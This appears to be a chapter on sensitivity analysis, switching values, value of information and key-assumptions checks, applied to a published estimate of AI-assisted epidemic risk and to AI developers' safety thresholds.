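A tornado diagram is easy to make in a spreadsheet. For models that mostly add things up, such as a project budget, it may be all the analysis anyone needs. In a risk chain, it can still show where more evidence would be wasted. Righetti's count of "everyone else" has a 90% range of 100 to 400 million people, but moving it from one end to the other changes the baseline by only 5%, so it isn't worth spending a month improving that number for the baseline.

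The diagrams also help catch mistakes. Saltelli and colleagues note that if the output depends strongly on an input everyone thought irrelevant, the analyst has either learned something about the system or found an error in the code. An input that should matter but has no bar is equally suspicious.

In a tornado diagram of a risk chain, the analyst should print the range and the evidence for it next to each bar. She should use a logarithmic axis, so that a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall have equal length. If the errors in several inputs are probably correlated, she should vary those inputs together and show them as one bar. An extra bar at the top, showing the joint 90% range from a simulation, would stop readers from mistaking the widest single bar for the total uncertainty. If the estimate compares a baseline with an AI scenario, each needs its own diagram.

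A reviewer's most useful request is for a second diagram with ranges chosen by someone who disagrees with the first analyst. If D and the PhDs' R stay at the top under both sets of ranges, that part of the ranking is probably sound. If E moves from fifth place to third, as it would with the two camps' values, the disagreement about E needs to be settled before anyone relies on the order of the bars below the top two.

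## Global sensitivity analysis

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once and divides the spread of the output among them. It starts from the kind of Monte Carlo simulation that produced Righetti's 90% ranges, but the analyst also records which input values produced each result. Venton and Wright (2024), in *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, a guide from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, treat that record as the difference between sensitivity analysis and uncertainty analysis.

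### The procedure

The analyst first gives each input a distribution, not just a range. Venton and Wright point out that sampling evenly between two bounds assumes a uniform distribution, even if the analyst doesn't say so. Righetti's range for R among biology PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year, with a central value of 0.3. Sampling evenly from that range would put 91% of the draws above 0.3 and move the median to 1.5, five times the central value. A lognormal distribution keeps the median at 0.3.

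She then decides which inputs are correlated. The three groups' values of R probably are, because some plots stay secret. She can draw the three values from a joint distribution with a chosen correlation, or add the share of secret plots as a separate input that affects all three. The second way is usually better because it makes the cause explicit and keeps the inputs independent of each other.

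The simulation then runs as usual, except that the computer stores the inputs and output of each draw together as a row. (Many analysts use Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from each, so that a smaller sample still covers the full range.)

The last step is to divide the spread in the output among the inputs. A simple way is to sort the rows by one input, cut them into 50 slices and average the output within each slice. The more these averages differ, the more knowing that input would help predict the output.

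### Sobol's indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol turned this idea into a pair of indices that are now the standard measures. The first-order index of input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = V( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) ÷ V(Y)

where V is the variance, E is the average and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ has a given value and everything else varies. The variance of the 50 slice averages, divided by the variance of all the outputs, approximates it. If the inputs are independent, as Saltelli and colleagues explain, Sᵢ is the fraction by which the variance would be expected to fall if someone could fix Xᵢ.

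The total index is

STᵢ = E( V[Y | every input except Xᵢ] ) ÷ V(Y)

The total index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are fixed. It includes the effect of Xᵢ alone and of every interaction involving Xᵢ. An input with a total index near zero can safely stay at its central value. A low first-order index doesn't justify this, since the input may matter a great deal in combination with others.

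For a risk chain with independent inputs, both indices can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Let Y = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ, and let cᵢ be the variance of Xᵢ divided by the square of its mean. Let M be the product of all the means and P be the product of all the terms (1 + cⱼ).

- The average of Xⱼ² is its squared mean times (1 + cⱼ), so the average of Y² is M²P and the variance of Y is M²(P − 1).
- With Xᵢ fixed, the average output is Xᵢ times the means of the others. The variance of that quantity is M²cᵢ.
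- With everything except Xᵢ fixed, the remaining variance is the variance of Xᵢ times the squares of the others. Its average is M²cᵢP ÷ (1 + cᵢ).

Dividing by the variance of Y gives

Sᵢ = cᵢ ÷ (P − 1)

STᵢ = [cᵢ ÷ (1 + cᵢ)] × [P ÷ (P − 1)]

In the chain of six lognormal factors, each factor has a tenfold 90% range and the product spans about 280-fold. For a lognormal factor, c is exp(σ²) − 1, which is 0.63 here, and P is 1.63 to the sixth power, or 18.9. Each first-order index is therefore c ÷ (P − 1), or 0.035, and each total index is 0.41. The six first-order indices add up to 0.21, so the other 79% of the variance comes from interactions, with 33% from pairs of factors, 28% from triples and the rest from larger groups. The total indices add up to 2.45 because each interaction counts once for every factor in it.

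Saltelli, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, distinguishes the goal of finding the single input whose true value would reduce the variance most from the goal of bringing the variance below a target by learning as few inputs as possible. In the six-factor chain, learning the first factor exactly removes 3.5% of the variance on average, and learning each of the others in turn removes a further 5.8%, 9.4%, 15%, 25% and 41%. Researchers would therefore have to learn five of the six factors exactly before they could expect the variance of the death toll to fall by half.

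### Deaths or logarithms

The same chain looks quite different if the analyst uses the logarithm of the death toll as the output. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the variances add and

Sᵢ = STᵢ = σᵢ² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Each of the six factors now has a share of one sixth, and the interactions vanish. These interactions came from multiplying the factors and from the choice of scale, so they are not evidence that the inputs influence each other in the real world.

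A reviewer who doesn't know the scale can easily misread a table of indices. A developer could truthfully write that no input accounts for more than 4% of the variance in deaths, and a reader might take that as proof that the estimate doesn't depend on any one assumption. But the input with the largest share accounts for 17% of the variance on the logarithmic scale, and its total index in deaths is 0.41.

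Biology workers with doctorates, who make 76% of the capable attempts in Righetti's baseline, are a realistic example. Their part of his model is the product of six inputs. The table uses lognormal distributions fitted to his published 90% ranges, so it won't exactly match his simulation.

| Input, biology PhDs | 90% range | First-order index, deaths | Total index, deaths | Share on log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
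| R, attempts | 100-fold | 0.035 | 0.86 | 38% |
| D, deaths in an epidemic | 100-fold | 0.035 | 0.86 | 38% |
| A, people | tenfold | 0.004 | 0.39 | 10% |
| L, laboratory success | tenfold | 0.004 | 0.39 | 10% |
| E, release becomes an epidemic | fourfold | 0.001 | 0.16 | 3% |
| O, operational success | 2.5-fold | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 2% |

The rows are in the same order in every column. This is always true for a product of independent lognormal inputs, because all three measures rise with the width of an input's range. But the values differ greatly between columns, and the first-order column adds up to only 0.08.

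Which scale is better depends on the purpose. Cost-benefit rules use expected deaths, which favours the raw scale. The logarithmic scale is better for finding where the orders of magnitude come from, and its shares are easy to explain to a committee. But it gives a tenfold fall the same weight as a tenfold rise, even though only the rise would make a release more dangerous.

Taking logarithms also makes the variance easier to estimate by simulation, because a few enormous results dominate the variance of a product. In the six-factor chain, the largest 0.1% of results account for about 63% of the average squared death toll. With 100,000 draws, the number Righetti used, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 120% of the variance. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 14 million draws. On the logarithmic scale, 100,000 draws give an error of less than 0.5%.

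Venton and Wright advise plotting each index against the sample size to see whether it has settled. In their example, a heart model with fourteen inputs, the total indices settled at around 700 samples, which would be far too few for the death toll of a risk chain. They also suggest adding a dummy input that has no effect on the output. Its index should be zero, so its computed value shows the size of the numerical error. They advise against some analysts' practice of rounding negative indices to 0 and indices above 1 to 1, because such values are a sign that the sample is too small.

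### Shapley, Borgonovo and Morris

In the six-factor chain, one of Sobol's two indices adds up to 0.21 across the factors and the other to 2.45, but most readers want shares that add up to 1. Shapley attribution provides them by adapting the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For each possible order of the inputs, it reveals their true values one by one and records how much variance each one removes, then averages the results over all the orders. In the six-factor chain, the first factor revealed removes 3.5% of the variance and the last removes 41%, and the average over all six places is one sixth.

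Shapley's shares are most useful when the inputs are correlated. Suppose the logarithms of the six factors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. On the logarithmic scale, each first-order index is then 0.58, because learning one factor reveals a lot about the other five. Each total index is only 0.03, because knowing five factors removes all but 3% of the output's variance. Neither index is a share of the variance. Venton and Wright, following a review by Emanuele Borgonovo and Elmar Plischke, conclude that splitting the variance is unsuitable for correlated inputs. Saltelli still defends the first-order index for the narrower purpose of choosing which input to investigate first. These positions are compatible, because 0.58 is a sound guide to what a researcher would gain by learning one factor, even though the six indices cannot be added. Shapley's shares are still one sixth each, so they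 add up to the whole variance.

Borgonovo's delta drops variance altogether. It compares the distribution of the output with the distribution after someone has fixed one input, and measures the area between the two curves:

δᵢ = ½ × E( ∫ | f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ) | dy )

Here f(y) is the density of the output, f(y | Xᵢ) is its density with Xᵢ fixed, and the average runs over all values of Xᵢ. Delta is 0 if fixing the input changes nothing and 1 if the curves never overlap. Each factor in the six-factor chain has a delta of about 0.14. Delta is the same for deaths and for their logarithm, because stretching the axis doesn't change the area between the curves. A developer therefore cannot improve it by choosing a convenient scale. But delta gives the same weight to a shift in the middle of the distribution as to an equal shift in the tail. Venton and Wright add that estimating the density curves takes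 a very large number of runs. A related method called PAWN takes less computation and uses the largest gap between cumulative curves, though Saltelli and two co-authors have criticised it for giving biased results when the analyst picks its settings badly.

Morris screening is for models too slow to run thousands of times. Max Morris proposed changing one input at a time and repeating this from many starting points across the input space. If changing an input has little effect from any starting point, that input can stay fixed. If the effect is large from some starting points and small from others, the input has a nonlinear effect or interacts with other inputs.

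| Measure | What an analyst uses it for | Each factor in the six-factor chain (deaths) | Model runs for 14 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | Choosing the input to investigate first | 0.035 | None beyond the original sample |
| Total index | Finding inputs that are safe to fix | 0.41 | 16 × sample size, so 160,000 for a sample of 10,000 |
| Shapley share | Dividing the variance into shares that add up to 1 | 0.17 | A calculation for each of 16,384 subsets, or a sample of them |
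| Borgonovo's delta | Measuring the shift in the whole distribution | 0.14 | None beyond the original sample, if it is large |
| Morris screening | Discarding unimportant inputs cheaply | A ranking only | About 150, with ten starting points |

A risk chain takes microseconds to calculate, so computing time is rarely a good reason to skip any of these methods. The exception is when a panel of experts has to reconsider its answer for every new combination of inputs, because then even 150 runs is too many.

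### The upper tail

All variance-based measures rest on the assumption that variance adequately summarizes the uncertainty. Saltelli concedes that this may fail for someone interested in the tails, and that some decision-makers care more about the 95th percentile. The tail matters in catastrophe estimates. In the six-factor chain, for example, the worst 5% of outcomes account for 53% of the expected deaths.

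Adding a seventh factor shows how badly variance can mislead. Suppose it equals 1 in 99% of draws and 100 in the other 1%, to represent a possibility that is unlikely but would make the outcome far worse. The other six factors still give a median of about 100 deaths a year. On the logarithmic scale, the seventh factor accounts for 7% of the variance, less than half the share of each of the others, so a reviewer might drop it. On the scale of deaths, its total index is 0.96, against 0.39 for each of the others, so it seems to matter far more than any of them.

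Neither figure is much help in deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The input's importance depends on the level of harm that concerns the decision-maker, and the formula for variance doesn't include that level. The rare factor equals 100 in only 9% of the simulated cases with more than 1,000 deaths a year, but in 58% of those with more than 10,000.

In Monte Carlo filtering, the analyst labels each row of the simulation as above or below the threshold that matters and compares the inputs in the two groups. An input with the same distribution in both groups has little effect on its own, though it may still matter in combination with others. The analyst can also make the label the output, 1 for above and 0 for below, and calculate Sobol's indices for it. Enormous results then count no more than any other result above the threshold, which also solves much of the numerical problem. Very high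 thresholds still need a large sample, since only about one draw in 120 crosses the 10,000-death threshold in this example. The same labels are the starting point for calculating the value of information, which is what better evidence would be worth.

### Yucca Mountain and the ranges supplied

None of these measures can correct a bad range, even when the arithmetic is right. In the chain for biology PhDs, narrowing D to a fourfold range, which moved it down the tornado diagram, also cuts its share of the variance on the logarithmic scale from 38% to 5%. Widening D's original range to a thousandfold, as Righetti does for a more severe scenario, raises its share from 38% to 58% and lowers R's from 38% to 26%.

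Saltelli's favourite example of this problem is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of the first American underground store for high-level nuclear waste. Engineers estimated the escape of radioactive material with a model that, by his count, had 286 sub-models. One important input was the percolation flux, the depth of water that sinks through the rock to the waste each year. In *Sensitivity auditing*, a seminar for European Commission officials, Saltelli (2011) gave the assumed range as 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. He said that new evidence could raise the input by four orders of magnitude, and that a sensitivity analysis over the old range is useless if the true figure is about 3,000 millimetres. The evidence was chlorine-36 found deep underground. Nuclear tests scattered this radioactive isotope over the world in the 1950s and 1960s, so some water must have reached that depth within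 a few decades.

The scientists' histories confirm the direction of the error but not its size. In *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, Flint, Flint and colleagues put rainfall over the site at about 170 millimetres a year, so 3,000 millimetres could not percolate through it every year. The 3,000 figure is probably a speed. The planned store lay about 300 metres down, and water that covers 300 metres in 40 or 50 years travels 6 to 7.5 metres a year. Water can run quickly down a thin crack while very little of it gets through. Flint and colleagues mention a change of four orders of magnitude, but it concerns the area of contact between cracks and rock in a computer model.

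Evidence from borehole temperatures and trapped water supported a flux of 5 to 10 millimetres a year. That is five to ten times the top of the range Saltelli quotes, which is still a serious miss. Flint and colleagues report that an assessment published in 1992 gave less than a 1% chance of a flux above 3 millimetres. Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues (2013), in *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*, describe what seems to be the same assessment as sampling an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 millimetre. That would give a 5% chance of exceeding 3 millimetres and a 0.7% chance of exceeding 5. On either account, hardly any simulated cases fell in the range the later evidence supported. The 1995 assessment used two alternative ranges for water entering the ground in the present climate, 0.01 to 0.05 and 0.5 to 2 millimetres, both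 below 5.

Saltelli's "useless" is too harsh. Rechard and colleagues found that uncertainty about percolation was usually important in explaining the spread of the results, so the analyses directed attention to the right input, although they could not show that its range was too low.

The range stayed low partly because of the model's structure. For about a decade, most modellers assumed that the pores of the rock had to be nearly full before water would run down the cracks. When they fed in the higher infiltration rates from field studies, the simulated rock became wetter than the real rock. Some scaled the field estimates down to fit the model. The first detailed description of the site, from 1983, had assumed 6 millimetres a year and flow through cracks. Flint and colleagues think it was perhaps closer to the truth than anything in the years between.

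Saltelli and colleagues warn that a sensitivity analysis does not explore uncertainty in any assumption the analyst leaves out of the inputs. The analyst can include some structural assumptions by adding a switch, an input that selects one version of the model or another at random. The Yucca Mountain teams did part of this in 1991 and 1993 by running a second version of their model, in which water flowed mainly through cracks, alongside the standard one. In the GovAI model, one switch could choose between a single E for all three groups and a separate E for each, and another could choose between two ways of treating the largest epidemics. If a switch has a high total index, the reviewer should next ask about the form of the model, because better numbers for the other inputs won't settle which version to use.

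## Switching values: how wrong an input must be to cross a tolerance line

A sensitivity index measures how much of the spread in an estimate comes from one input, but it doesn't show whether that input could change a decision. To find that out, a reviewer needs a tolerance line, the level of risk above which the decision changes, for instance from release to no release. An input's switching value is the value at which the risk estimate crosses this line. The reviewer then asks whether the true value could plausibly be that far from the assumed one.

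British civil servants use switching values when they appraise public spending under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026). HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through a fictitious project called Option Willow, which costs £2 million to set up. Over five years, its benefits are worth £3,540,000 and its other costs come to £958,000, both after inflation and discounting. The project stops being value for money when its net benefit falls to zero, so the switching value of the set-up cost is £3,540,000 − £958,000 = £2,582,000, which is 29% above the planned cost. An analyst can also find this value by trying different set-up costs in a spreadsheet until the net benefit reaches zero.

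In the same example, if equipment costs are 20% higher than forecast, the net benefit falls from £582,000 to £507,000. At that rate, they would have to be about 155% higher to reduce the net benefit to zero, so the equipment forecast could be badly wrong without changing the decision. If set-up and equipment costs both exceeded their forecasts by the same percentage, about 25% would be enough.

Whether 29% is a comfortable margin depends on how wrong such forecasts usually are. HM Treasury requires civil servants to raise their cost estimates to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to be too hopeful about key assumptions. For an unusual civil engineering project without better evidence of its own, the upper-bound adjustment is 66%. A project of that type with Willow's figures would fail the test. Nobody has a comparable record of past errors in AI risk estimates, so a reviewer has to compare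 the switching value with the input's plausible range.

### Single switching values in the GovAI model

In a pure product, every input has the same switching factor. If the estimate lies a factor m below the line, any one input has to be m times higher to reach it. The GovAI model adds up three groups of people, so an input that belongs to one group has to rise further, by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) ÷ s

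where s is the group's share of the attempts.

Suppose a regulator set the tolerance line at a 2% yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. With AI coaching and O at 26%, the hand-calculated chance is 1.14%, so m is 1.76. The table gives the switching values of six inputs and the top of the 90% range for each in Righetti's baseline.

| Input | Value with AI coaching | Switching value for a 2% line | Top of baseline 90% range |
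|---|---|---|---|
| E, release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 35% | 40% |
| R, STEM graduates, per million a year | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| R, biology PhDs, per million a year | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| R, everyone else, per million a year | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| A, biology PhDs | 150,000 | 690,000 | 400,000 |
| L, biology PhDs | 40% | 183% | 50% |

Any of the first four inputs could push the estimate over the tolerance line while staying within its range. The number of biology PhDs would have to be well outside its range to do so. Their laboratory success rate could not push the estimate over the line alone, even at 100%. A reviewer with limited time can check these two inputs last.

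If O is the same for STEM graduates and everyone else, its switching value is 51%, the point at which the estimate reaches 2%. Righetti's document gives O as 26% in one place and 50% in another, and moving from the first figure to the second uses up almost the whole margin.

### When several inputs are wrong together

An estimate can cross the line without any input being far out. If k inputs multiply and all of them are too low by the same factor, the estimate reaches the line when that factor is

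f = m^(1/k)

This is the joint switching value. The table gives the percentage by which each input's true value must exceed its stated value.

| Distance below the line | One input alone | Three inputs together | Six inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% | 26% | 12% |
| 10 times | 900% | 115% | 47% |
| 100 times | 9,900% | 364% | 115% |

A twofold margin disappears if the true values of six multiplied inputs are each 12% higher than estimated, and a tenfold margin disappears if they are each 47% higher. The GovAI baseline has fourteen inputs, but k is still six because each group's chain multiplies six of them.

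How likely this is depends on the ranges. In the six-factor chain used earlier, each input has a tenfold 90% range, which gives it a 16% chance of being more than twice its median and a 0.05% chance of being more than ten times its median. For the product of all six, those chances are 34% and 9%, or 41% and 24% if the inputs have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. A developer could truthfully report that no single input has even a 0.1% chance of using up a tenfold margin, although the inputs together have a 9% chance of doing so, or 24% if they are correlated.

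When two inputs vary, a reviewer can tabulate the combinations. The next table does this for laboratory success and attempts among STEM graduates in the AI scenario, with all other inputs held at the values above. Each figure is the yearly chance of an epidemic, and figures above the 2% line are in bold.

| L, STEM graduates | R = 0.03 | R = 0.06 | R = 0.10 | R = 0.15 | R = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
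| 6% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% | **2.3%** |
| 11% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.6% | **2.2%** | **3.9%** |
| 16% | 0.9% | 1.4% | **2.1%** | **2.9%** | **5.4%** |
| 21% | 1.1% | 1.8% | **2.6%** | **3.7%** | **7.0%** |

The estimate doesn't cross the tolerance line if only L rises from 11% to 16%, or if only R rises from 0.06 to 0.10 per million. It does cross the line if both rise, and these two inputs are likely to rise together.

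### The $100 billion line

Righetti compares his result with OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which his summary gives as $100 billion. His estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year comes to $105 billion before rounding, and he writes that an AI system with both coaching abilities would meet the definition.

If the line is $100 billion, the estimate is 5% above it. It would drop below if each of the six inputs were 1% lower, or if the value of a life were $8.3 million. (Righetti leaves out non-fatal damage, which would push the figure up.) The median reviewer's figures rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths, so the added deaths are about 6,000 and the cost is about $53 billion. To reach $100 billion, the reviewers' inputs would each have to be about 11% too low. The six subject-matter experts alone put the rise at 2,000 deaths, or about $18 billion, so the line is almost six times higher than their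 figure. These subtractions are rough, because the difference between two medians is not generally the median of the difference.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) words the economic part of the definition differently, as "hundreds of billions of dollars". That suggests at least $200 billion. To reach that, Righetti's estimate would have to be 1.9 times as large, and the median reviewer's 3.8 times. But thousands of deaths are enough on their own to meet the definition, and all three estimates (12,000, 6,000 and 2,000 a year) are that high. So is the baseline of 2,000 deaths a year, which involves no AI system.

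A more basic problem with using the definition as a tolerance line is that it gives the size of a harm but no probability or period of time. The figure of 12,000 deaths a year is an average over many years with no epidemic and a few in which a great many people die. In Righetti's model, an epidemic kills at least 10,000 people by definition, so every epidemic counts as a severe harm. The definition leaves open how large a yearly chance of an epidemic OpenAI would accept.

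The definition dates from April 2025, and OpenAI intends to replace the framework that contains it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came near the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to place Astra at that level. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no revised version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

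### Median, mean or chance of exceeding the line

Whether an estimate crosses the line also depends on which summary of it a reviewer uses, such as the mean or the median. Righetti's "expected deaths" look like medians, as the earlier hand calculation suggested. Multiplying his printed chance of 0.15% a year by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750, but he prints 2,000. In his more severe scenario, where AI also helps to discover viruses, the yearly chance is 1.3% and the average epidemic kills 10 million people. The product is 130,000, but he prints 52,000.

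The lognormal fit that puts the means about four times higher takes σ from each printed range:

σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile) ÷ 3.29

That gives 1.67 for the baseline and 1.68 for the AI scenario, and means of about 8,000 and 58,000 deaths. A second method roughly agrees. Fitting the same kind of distribution to the yearly chance of an epidemic gives mean chances of 0.35% and 2.6%, and multiplying by 2.5 million deaths gives 8,600 and 65,000. If anything, the mean for the AI scenario is too low, because the printed median of 14,000 lies below the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, which suggests a longer upper tail than the fit allows.

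All of this is arithmetic on published figures, not Righetti's own output. The table applies it to the comparison with OpenAI's line.

| Summary | Added deaths a year | Value at $8.75 million per life | Above $100 billion? | Above $200 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' medians | 2,000 | $18 billion | No | No |
| All reviewers' medians | 6,000 | $53 billion | No | No |
| Righetti's printed figures | 12,000 | $105 billion | Barely | No |
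| Righetti's printed chance × 2.5 million deaths | 22,500 | $197 billion | Yes | Almost |
| All reviewers, mean from lognormal fit | 31,000 | $270 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Righetti, mean from lognormal fit | 50,000 | $435 billion | Yes | Yes |

The reviewers' row with the fitted mean is the roughest, because its range combines the median answers of eleven people. Even so, using the mean instead of the median changes the reviewers' result by a factor of five, which is more than the difference between their estimate and Righetti's.

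For a cost-benefit decision, the mean is the right summary because it gives full weight to a small chance of an enormous death toll. HM Treasury likewise asks civil servants to give expected values, along with the key uncertainties, in its model summary table. But a few extreme simulated results dominate the mean. In a lognormal distribution as wide as Righetti's, there is an 80% chance that the true value is below the mean, and changing an upper tail that nobody can check would change the verdict. The median is less sensitive to extreme results, but it ignores how bad the bad cases are, which matters in an estimate of catastrophic risk.

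The third option is the probability of exceedance, the chance that the quantity is above the line. Suppose the added deaths are lognormally distributed, with the same relative uncertainty as the total in the AI scenario. Righetti's figures then give a 51% chance that the true cost is above $100 billion a year and a 35% chance that it is above $200 billion. With the reviewers' medians, the chances are 36% and 24%. Someone who knows only that the reviewers' median is half the $100 billion line might call the risk acceptable, but might reconsider on learning that the chance of exceeding the line is about one in three.

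To use exceedance, the decision-maker has to choose how sure she wants to be that the risk is below the line. If she chooses 95%, the 95th percentile has to be below the line. In the AI scenario the 95th percentile is about 22 times the median (305,000 against 14,000), so the median would have to be less than about 1/22 of the line.

### What better evidence is worth

Switching values give the distance to the line, but a reviewer also wants to know which inputs are worth studying further. Health economists answer this with the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. It is the average gain from learning one input exactly before making the decision:

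EVPPI(X) = E[ best option's expected benefit, given X ] − best option's expected benefit now

An analyst can calculate the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for an input X from the same simulation output she used for Sobol indices. She sorts the rows by X, cuts them into slices, calculates the average benefit of each option within each slice, and records the highest average. The EVPPI is the average of those highest values minus the average benefit of the option that is best overall. If the same option is best in every slice, the EVPPI is zero, however much X contributes to the variance.

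The six-factor chain has a median of 100 deaths a year and a mean of about 435. At Righetti's value of a life, the mean is a loss of $3.8 billion a year. A developer can release the model as it is or add a protection that removes the whole risk at a fixed yearly cost. The value of learning one or all of the six inputs depends on that cost.

| Yearly cost of the protection | Best choice now | Value of learning one input | Value of learning all six |
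|---|---|---|---|
| $0.35 billion | Protect | Under $0.1 million | $57 million |
| $1.75 billion | Protect | $117 million | $790 million |
| $3.8 billion | A tie | $1.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $35 billion | Release as it is | $2 million | $710 million |

The estimate is equally uncertain in all four rows, but information about one input is worth ten thousand times more in the third row than in the first. When the protection is cheap, almost no finding about a single input would make it a bad buy, so the developer should buy it and skip the study. A study of one input can be worth a lot when the protection's cost is near the expected harm. The last column stays large even in the bottom row because the harm could be far above its mean if several inputs are high at once.

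The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is an upper limit on the value of researching an input, since no real study measures an input perfectly. It can also be wrong because the input ranges are wrong. If an analyst gives an input a range too narrow to change the decision, its EVPPI will be close to zero, and research that could expose the mistake will appear not to be worth doing.

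### Scenario discovery

EVPPI needs a probability distribution for every input, and experts may not agree on one for something like the misuse base rate. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, does not require that agreement at first. The analyst starts from a proposed decision, runs the model on thousands of combinations of inputs spread across their ranges, and marks those in which the decision turns out badly. She then looks for a simple description of the bad cases, a step called scenario discovery.

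A computer usually does the search, trimming the space of inputs to a box where bad cases are common. Analysts judge a box by its coverage, the share of all bad cases that are inside it, and its density, the share of cases inside it that are bad. They also want the box to involve few inputs, so that people can discuss it.

For example, suppose the analyst spreads the two STEM inputs evenly on a logarithmic scale, with L between 3% and 30% and R between 0.006 and 0.6 attempts per million. The yearly chance of an epidemic exceeds 2% in 29% of the combinations. The box "L above 6% and R above 0.1" contains 80% of those combinations (its coverage), and 86% of the combinations inside the box exceed 2% (its density). A smaller box, with L above 10% and R above 0.15, has a density of 100% but a coverage of only 49%.

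In the first box, the release crosses the line if AI helps more than about one in seventeen STEM graduates through the laboratory stage and more than one in ten million STEM graduates tries each year. An expert can argue about whether that could happen without having to supply a distribution. The 29% depends on how widely the analyst spread the inputs, so it is not a probability. Scenario discovery will not find an omitted pathway, because a box can only involve inputs that are in the model.

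### Vague and contested lines

All these methods need a tolerance line, and AI developers' lines are hard to determine. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The 50-death threshold is far below the thousands of deaths in the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) says "remains the foundation" for managing its most serious risks. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

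OpenAI gives no number for the probability in either document. In the newer one, it refers to "foreseeable and material risks" and "appropriate safety margins" without saying what chance is material or how wide a margin is appropriate. In the older one, it promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for those safeguards "super vague" and complains that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough.

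The problem is wider than one company. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, found no authoritative and generally accepted thresholds for severe AI risk. It describes companies' thresholds for cyberattacks as typically lacking grounding in specific threat models, and governments' thresholds as vague or high-level. It calls for quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, uses a threshold of this kind for cost-effectiveness when it assesses drugs.

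A single switching value for AI risk is of limited use when the tolerance line is arbitrary, but a reviewer can run the calculation backwards and report which lines would make the decision right. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Someone who would accept at most 0.1% can reject an unprotected release without settling any of the disputes about inputs, and someone who would accept 15% can approve it. For someone whose limit is around 1%, the answer depends on the inputs and on the choice of summary, so further research is worth paying for.

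The same calculation reveals a tolerance line that a developer has never stated. A developer that accepts Righetti's estimate and releases such a model without protections is accepting about a 1% chance per year of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. A reviewer can ask whether the developer is willing to put that in writing.

Even in public spending, where the arithmetic is much firmer, a threshold is not supposed to settle a decision by itself. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* says that the department does not endorse arbitrary thresholds for the ratio of benefits to costs, and that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value for money, since some benefits have no price. A similar allowance for AI risk would be reasonable, provided the developer names the unpriced benefit and fixes its tolerance line before it sees the estimate, so that it cannot set the line just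 above the result.

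## Key-assumptions checks

Sensitivity analysis and switching values test only the inputs that someone has quantified. The GovAI model has no number for terrorist organisations, so a tornado diagram of it will have no bar for them. A key-assumptions check can find such gaps. The reviewer lists what must be true for an estimate to support a decision, then works out which items could be false.

A key assumption is one that would change the decision if it were false. People often confuse it with an input, a premise or a caveat. An input is a number or distribution in the risk chain, such as Righetti's 20% for E. Some key assumptions justify an input (for example, that public records are a fair guide to how often people try), while others are the reason an input is missing. A premise is any statement the argument needs, even an undisputed one, such as the rule that deaths equal epidemics times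 deaths per epidemic. A caveat is a warning attached to a result. Righetti notes that his figures assume no safeguards, which is only a caveat for someone who wants to understand the danger but a key assumption for a developer deciding whether to release a protected model.

### The Tradecraft Primer's four steps

Key-assumptions checks come from intelligence analysis. After American agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes, they promoted structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods meant to expose analysts' reasoning and catch their biases. The standard manual is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). According to the web summary *Key Assumptions Check*, the manual defines a key assumption as a hypothesis that analysts have accepted as true and built an assessment on, often without noticing. The procedure has four steps.

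1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it. For the GovAI model and the 2% tolerance line used earlier, it would be: "With AI coaching the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic is 1.14%, so the release is tolerable."
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Challenge each premise. Why must it be true, and would it still be true under other conditions?
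4. Cut the list down to the premises the conclusion can't do without, and note what information would show that one of them has failed.

Step 2 is the hardest because people rarely list beliefs they don't know they hold. One way to find these beliefs in a risk chain is to look for inputs that stay the same between the baseline and the scenario. E and D are the same in both, which assumes that AI helps attackers but not the people who detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. This assumption makes the risk look too high. If AI halved E, for example, the estimate would fall from 1.14% to 0.57%.

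A key-assumptions check is most useful at the start of a project. Analysts can also run one before finalising a judgement, or when a group has worked on a problem so long that its members have stopped questioning their view of it.

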